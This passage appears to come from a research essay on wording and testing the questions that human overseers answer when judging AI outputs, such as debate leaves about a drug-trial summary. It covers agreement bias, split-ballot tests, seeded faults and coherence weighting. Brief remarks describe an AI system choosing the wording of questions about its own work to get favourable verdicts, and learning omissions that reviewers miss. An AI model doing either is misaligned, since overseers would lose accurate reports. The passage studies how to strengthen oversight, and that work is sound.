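The leaf question also has to supply the context the claim needs. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pradhan and colleagues. An annotator asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may not know whether the dog has to be a real animal, whether a wolf counts, or what to do if only part of the dog is visible. Pradhan and colleagues suggest having some annotators look for ambiguous cases first, then labelling a few of these and adding them to the instructions as examples, which is also expert practice. For "How many patients withdrew?", the examples might include a patient who died and one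 who stopped taking the drug but kept coming to the clinic.

The overseer should settle the wording before anyone with a stake in the answer sees it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that minor choices of wording or model could shift AI annotators' results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues warn in the paper that researchers could try different prompts until they get the result they want. An AI system that could word the questions about its own work would have the same opportunity. In debate, the overseer can't write every leaf in advance, because the debaters decide what to dispute. But the overseer could write templates beforehand, such as "According to page __, how many patients __?", and let debaters fill in only the blanks. The case for settling the wording early is an argument about incentives, since nobody has measured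 how much it improves accuracy.

### Checks of fact

Reviewers should answer all the yes-or-no questions before any follow-ups, so that they can't save time by saying no. They would first mark which harms the summary mentions, then explain their marks. The evidence on question order is unusually good, because Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues compared answers with administrative records in 2014.

Splitting a count into categories is worth doing only if reviewers will then count the cases one by one. Two studies that checked people's answers against records support this. Menon (1997) used diaries, and Belli and colleagues (2000) used telephone bills, although the telephone study was small. If reviewers will estimate anyway, the overseer should ask for a single total.

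A yes-or-no leaf should be worded one way for some reviewers and the opposite way for others, and the results averaged. Suppose 20% of reviewers agree with any statement, and 45% of the rest think the summary mentions a hospital admission. If the leaf is "The summary mentions a hospital admission", 20% + 0.8 × 45% = 56% will agree, a majority created by agreement bias. If it is "The summary does not mention a hospital admission", only 36% will disagree. The average of 56% and 36% is 46%, which is below half, as it is among the reviewers who considered the question. Averaging pulls the result towards 50%, but agreement bias can no longer push it past 50%. Hill and Roberts compared opposite wordings with each other, not with the truth, so the support for this rule is only that it makes answers more coherent.

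### Estimates

The overseer should leave a quantity whole if people already know it fairly well. The overseer should split a large, unfamiliar quantity if people know its parts much better, then combine the parts with a formula. The evidence comes from Armstrong and colleagues in 1975 and MacGregor and Armstrong in 1994, who measured accuracy by scoring answers against almanac figures.

Most of the evidence on probability questions concerns coherence. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found less subadditivity when people estimated frequencies than when they judged the probability of a single case, so the overseer should ask for a frequency, at least where a real group of similar cases exists.

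The list of options should stay the same from case to case. Fox and Clemen's 2005 experiments imply that if reviewers choose among five explanations for one drug's withdrawals and ten for another's, the second drug may look safer just because its list is longer. With a fixed list, the tendency to give each option an equal share affects every drug in the same way. This makes comparisons between drugs fairer, but the bias remains, so a verdict that depends on a threshold can still be wrong. The evidence for this rule also concerns only coherence.

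Reviewers should judge the whole event as well as its parts. A gap between the two judgments, like the one Hill found among search planners in 2012, is a sign of error. It makes sense to ask about the whole last, so that reviewers can draw on their thinking about the parts. The evidence again concerns coherence rather than accuracy, because Hill's missing hunter was fictional and there was no true answer to check against.

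### Evaluative judgments

Some evaluative questions should stay whole because the answer depends on how the parts of a text work together. Narrower questions can still help reviewers prepare. The evidence on accuracy is indirect. Chen, Sriram and colleagues found in 2022 that even good answers to subquestions predicted a fact-checker's verdict poorly.

Where separate criteria make sense, a formula should combine them, and reviewers should also give an overall rating that the overseer can compare with the formula's result. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's argument for formulas draws on predictions that could be checked later, but for judgments of text, the known gain is the increase in agreement that Saeidi and colleagues found in 2021.

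A question should name the quality to be rated instead of asking reviewers to agree with a statement. Research on agreement bias supports avoiding agreement questions, but the advice to name the quality rests mostly on expert practice. The points on the scale also need explaining. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards, and other research suggests that ratings near the middle of a scale are the least stable. Camuffo and colleagues recommend defining each point with a concrete example, a long-standing practice in research with human raters.

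### Three leaves rewritten

The table applies these rules to three poor leaves about the drug trial.

| Poor leaf | Rewritten leaf |
|---|---|
| Do you agree that the summary covers the withdrawals accurately and completely? | The table on page 112 lists patients who left the trial early for any reason, including death. How many does it list for the drug group? |
| How likely is it that nausea, dizziness or some other side effect made patients drop out? | Each group had 200 patients. Thirty left the drug group early and 12 left the placebo group. Imagine 100 trials with these results and the same recorded reasons for leaving. In how many was the drug the main cause of the difference, and in how many was it something else? |
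| Isn't it misleading to hide the withdrawals? | The summary doesn't mention that 30 of the 200 patients on the drug left early and 170 stayed, or that 12 of the 200 on the placebo left and 188 stayed. How much would this change a typical patient's view of how easy the drug is to tolerate: not at all, slightly, moderately or a great deal? |

The first poor leaf asks the reviewer to agree with two claims at once. The new version asks for one number and specifies where to find it and whether deaths count. Separate leaves would ask for the placebo figure and ask whether the summary gives either number. Completeness is a judgment, so the third leaf covers it instead.

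The second poor leaf names side effects but no rival explanations. It is also ambiguous, because it could be read as asking whether side effects made any patient drop out, which they almost certainly did, while the recombination rule depends on the difference between the groups. The new version asks about that difference and gives no examples for either side. It has two options, so reviewers who tend to give each option an equal share will be drawn towards 50%, which is also the rule's threshold. Asking for a frequency may help only a little, because the 100 trials are imaginary and some reviewers will think of a percentage instead.

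In the third, "isn't" and "hide" both suggest the answer, and "misleading" could refer to the writer's intention or to the effect on readers. The new version asks only about the effect, and it gives the number who stayed alongside the number who left so neither dominates. No wording of the leaf can settle which answers count as misleading, so the overseer still has to set that threshold beforehand in the recombination rule, perhaps at "moderately" and above.

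### Interviews and expert review

People have trouble noticing what is unclear in a leaf question they wrote themselves. Survey designers check draft questions for such faults in two main ways. In a cognitive interview, someone answers the draft question while thinking aloud, and the interviewer asks things like "How did you arrive at your answer?" In an expert review, specialists in questionnaire design read the draft and list the problems they expect.

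Cognitive interviews are good at exposing misunderstandings, but designers usually hold too few. Blair, Conrad and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006). They deliberately damaged the wording of 60 survey questions and held 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. They then drew repeated samples from the 90 interviews to estimate how many problems a smaller project would have found.

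| Interviews | Problems found on average | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 22% |
| 15 | 93 | 44% |
| 50 | 169 | 80% |

Small samples caught a larger proportion of the problems that experts considered serious, but they still missed some. If one reviewer in ten misreads a leaf, five interviews have a 41% chance of including one who does, 15 have a 79% chance, and 30 have a 96% chance.

Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether cognitive interviews or expert review better predicts the quality of answers. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, tested 15 questions, some of which they had made vague on purpose. They measured a question's validity by how closely its answers correlated with answers to a related question. Questions that gave people trouble in cognitive interviews tended to have lower validity (a correlation of −0.56), while the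 ratings of four experts had no significant relationship with validity. Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, used questions whose answers researchers had checked against records. Expert review explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews 7%, and the two together 41%.

The studies may disagree because they measured quality differently. Maitland's result favours expert review, and it is more relevant to checks of fact because records exist only for facts. Cognitive interviews may be more useful for evaluative leaves, where the main danger is that people understand the question differently. This reading is tentative because it rests on two small sets of questions, and Maitland recommends using several methods.

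Revising a question to fix a problem doesn't always improve it. Yan and colleagues describe an experiment by DeMaio and Landreth (2004) in which three teams interviewed people about a questionnaire and then revised it. Only one team's revision had fewer problems than the original. They also cite work by Conrad and Blair suggesting that many problems found in interviews are false alarms. An overseer should therefore test the revised leaf question too.

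The Survey Quality Predictor, software described in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026), can give a quick first estimate of an evaluative leaf's quality from features such as its topic, length and number of answer categories. It was trained on 6,218 attitude questions and no factual ones, so it is little use for checks of fact. Felderer and colleagues recommend combining its predictions with a review of the question's content. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, an earlier version tended to predict higher quality for the questions that experts rated worse.

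### Testing two wordings against each other

AISI proposes experiments with people to test whether small changes in the input to an oversight protocol change its output. The simplest such experiment is a split-ballot test of one leaf. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether mentioning only the patients who left would change the answers to the third rewritten leaf. The overseer splits the panel randomly in half and gives each half one of the two wordings. Both halves judge the same summaries, and the overseer counts "moderately" or "a great deal" as yes.

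The number of judgments needed for each wording is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares of yes answers under the two wordings. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell 50% from 60%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 91 judgments per wording, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

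These judgments must be independent, but answers from the same reviewer are not. If each reviewer gives *m* answers and any two of those answers have a correlation of *r*, the overseer needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many judgments. With 20 answers per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, or about 1,117 judgments from 56 reviewers for each wording. Asking more reviewers fewer questions each reduces the total number of judgments needed.

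Suppose the test finds 38% yes for one wording and 48% for the other. If the wordings are equivalent, at least one result is off by five points or more, but the test can't show which. If the wordings might differ in meaning, the overseer has to go back to cognitive interviews to find out how people read them.

Finding no difference between two wordings doesn't prove that they work equally well or that either is accurate. If both get 50% yes from 385 judgments each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way. Reviewers could also give the same number of yes answers under both wordings but to different summaries, so the overseer should also compare the answers for each summary. Most importantly, both wordings may lead reviewers to the same error, such as one caused by the word "mild" in the report.

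### Seeded questions with known answers

To find out which wording is more accurate, the overseer needs some questions with known answers. The overseer mixes these seeded questions in with the real ones without telling reviewers which are which. For the drug trial, someone who has read all 300 pages could write some summaries that leave out an important harm and others that don't.

The seeds should include both faulty and faultless summaries. If 90% of them had faults, a reviewer who always answered "faulty" would score 90%. The overseer should also record separately how often reviewers catch a real fault and how often they report one that isn't there.

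With these rates, the overseer can interpret the earlier result of 38% and 48%. Suppose that on the seeds, reviewers with the first wording catch 80% of real faults and wrongly report a fault in 10% of faultless summaries. With the second wording, the rates are 90% and 20%. If *q* is the share of real summaries that reviewers call faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the true share of faulty summaries is

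*t* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the first wording, this is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 40%. For the second, it is (0.48 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), also 40%. The first wording was off by two percentage points and the second by eight, which the split-ballot test alone could not show. The second wording still catches more real faults, so it may be the better choice if a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm.

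Seeds also need fewer judgments if the aim is only to compare accuracy. By the same sample-size formula, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 197 independent judgments per wording.

The correction assumes that reviewers do as well on real summaries as on seeded ones. They may not, because a planted omission is probably easier to spot than one that an AI system learned to make. In debate, the leaves that reach a judge may differ from the questions the overseer thought to seed. Measuring Irving's ε on ordinary questions has the same problem. Some evaluative questions have no answer that anyone can establish, so seeds can't test them.

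Seeding may also help reviewers stay attentive. AISI notes that this is hard for people checking AI systems for rare failures, because almost all the work they see will be acceptable. Planted faults would give them something to find, although reviewers who find faults often may also start to imagine them.

Some labelling projects score each worker against the majority instead of against known answers. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) uses this method to estimate each worker's accuracy and weight their votes. The method can identify careless workers, but it fails when most workers make the same error. If the word "mild" misleads most of a panel, the few reviewers it doesn't mislead will look inaccurate, and their votes will count for less.

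### "Don't know" and confidence

Reviewers who don't know an answer often guess, especially if they are paid for each answer. *Double or Nothing* (2014) identifies this as a source of errors in crowdsourced labels and recommends an "I'm not sure" option. In an experiment in *Millionaire* (2018), wrong labels for speech clips became very rare when people could skip, because most of them skipped the difficult clips. This left fewer labels for the clips where help was most needed.

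Letting people decline to answer a factual question seems to lose little knowledge. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. For opinion questions, however, *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which offering "don't know" affected the estimates. Offering it on an evaluative leaf likewise leaves out the judgments of reviewers who choose it, and those reviewers may differ from the rest.

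The value of a "don't know" option depends on how people would otherwise guess. If 40 of 100 reviewers know the answer to a yes-or-no leaf question and the other 60 guess at random, the vote will be about 70 to 30 for the right answer. If something in the text leads 80% of the guessers to the wrong answer, the vote is only 52 to 48. With a "don't know" option, it could be 40 to 0, but only if the 60 realise that they are guessing, because people who are confident in a wrong answer won't choose "don't know".

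Pay has to reward reviewers for using the "unsure" option honestly. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that "unsure" should earn something too, which means the same budget buys fewer labels. Suppose a correct answer earns $1, a wrong answer nothing and a skip 70 cents. Reviewers then earn more on average by answering only when they have more than a 70% chance of being right. The overseer must know the correct answers to apply this rule, so pay would have to depend on the seeded questions.

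Confidence ratings give more information than a "don't know" box. If reviewers make independent errors on a yes-or-no leaf and know their own chance *p* of being right, the best rule weights each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% reviewer outweighs five 60% reviewers.

That is far too much influence for someone who only feels 90% sure. People in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment were badly overconfident, although confident judges were somewhat more accurate than others in the debates Carro and colleagues ran in 2026. It is safer to check how often "90% sure" answers to the seeded questions are right, and to use that figure in the formula. If the figure is 70%, the weight falls from 2.2 to 0.85.

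### Correcting inconsistent probabilities

Probabilities that don't add up can be improved even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a reviewer gives a 60% chance that the drug was the main cause of the extra withdrawals, a 20% chance that it was luck, and a 65% chance that it was one or the other. Only one thing can be the main cause, so the first two probabilities should sum to the third, but they sum to 80%.

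Coherence correction replaces the answers with the consistent set that has the smallest sum of squared changes. Here it subtracts five percentage points from each of the first two answers and adds five to the third, giving 55%, 15% and 70%.

This correction can't increase the total squared error, because the right probabilities are consistent, and moving to the nearest consistent set never takes the answers further from any other consistent set. It can still make individual answers worse. If the evidence supports 60%, 20% and 80%, the reviewer's first two answers were exactly right, and the correction made both wrong. But the total squared error fell from 225 to 150, because the third answer improved by more than the first two worsened.

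The nearest consistent set can also contain absurd answers. The Tel Aviv physicians' answers about the retired farmer were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. The correction changes them to about 0%, 9%, 38% and 52%, which implies that a man who has just had a heart attack has no chance of dying in hospital. Dividing each answer by the total gives a more plausible 9% for that outcome, but without the mathematical guarantee. An overseer who needs one particular leaf answer, rather than the whole set, should check how the correction changes it.

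The same calculation can show which reviewers deserve more weight. One common formula is

weight = *e*^(−*β* × *d*)

where *d* is the distance between the original and corrected answers (the square root of the sum of squared changes) and *β* sets how severely to penalise inconsistency. In the example, *d* is 0.087, so with *β* at 10 the reviewer gets a weight of 0.42, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent reviewer.

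Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked for extra related probabilities and used them to correct and weight the answers. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data from 58 students who had judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. They corrected everyone's answers first to isolate the effect of weighting, which then reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. Both studies measured accuracy against statements known to be true or false, but both figures are best cases.

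Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when the students judged them one after another. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who see related questions together can make their answers add up without knowing anything about the subject. When 60 other questions separate the related ones, people who know the answers will still be consistent, but people who are guessing usually won't. An overseer who uses this method should therefore scatter related leaf questions through the questionnaire.

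Weighting answers by consistency also requires related questions about the same leaf. A student's consistency on other topics only weakly predicted accuracy, and it had almost no predictive value when related statements were presented together. In the design that Collins and colleagues analysed, each weight depended on three judgments, so the method could roughly triple the number of questions.

Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0% for Armstrong, 100% for Aldrin and 100% for one or the other. Those answers are consistent, so they need no correction and get full weight. Zhu and colleagues found that coherent judges tend to be more accurate, so coherent but wrong answers should usually be exceptions, but they become common when something misleads most of the panel. In the first section's example of three reviewers, the two who gave the same coherent but wrong answers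 would outweigh the third, whose incoherent answers were much more accurate.
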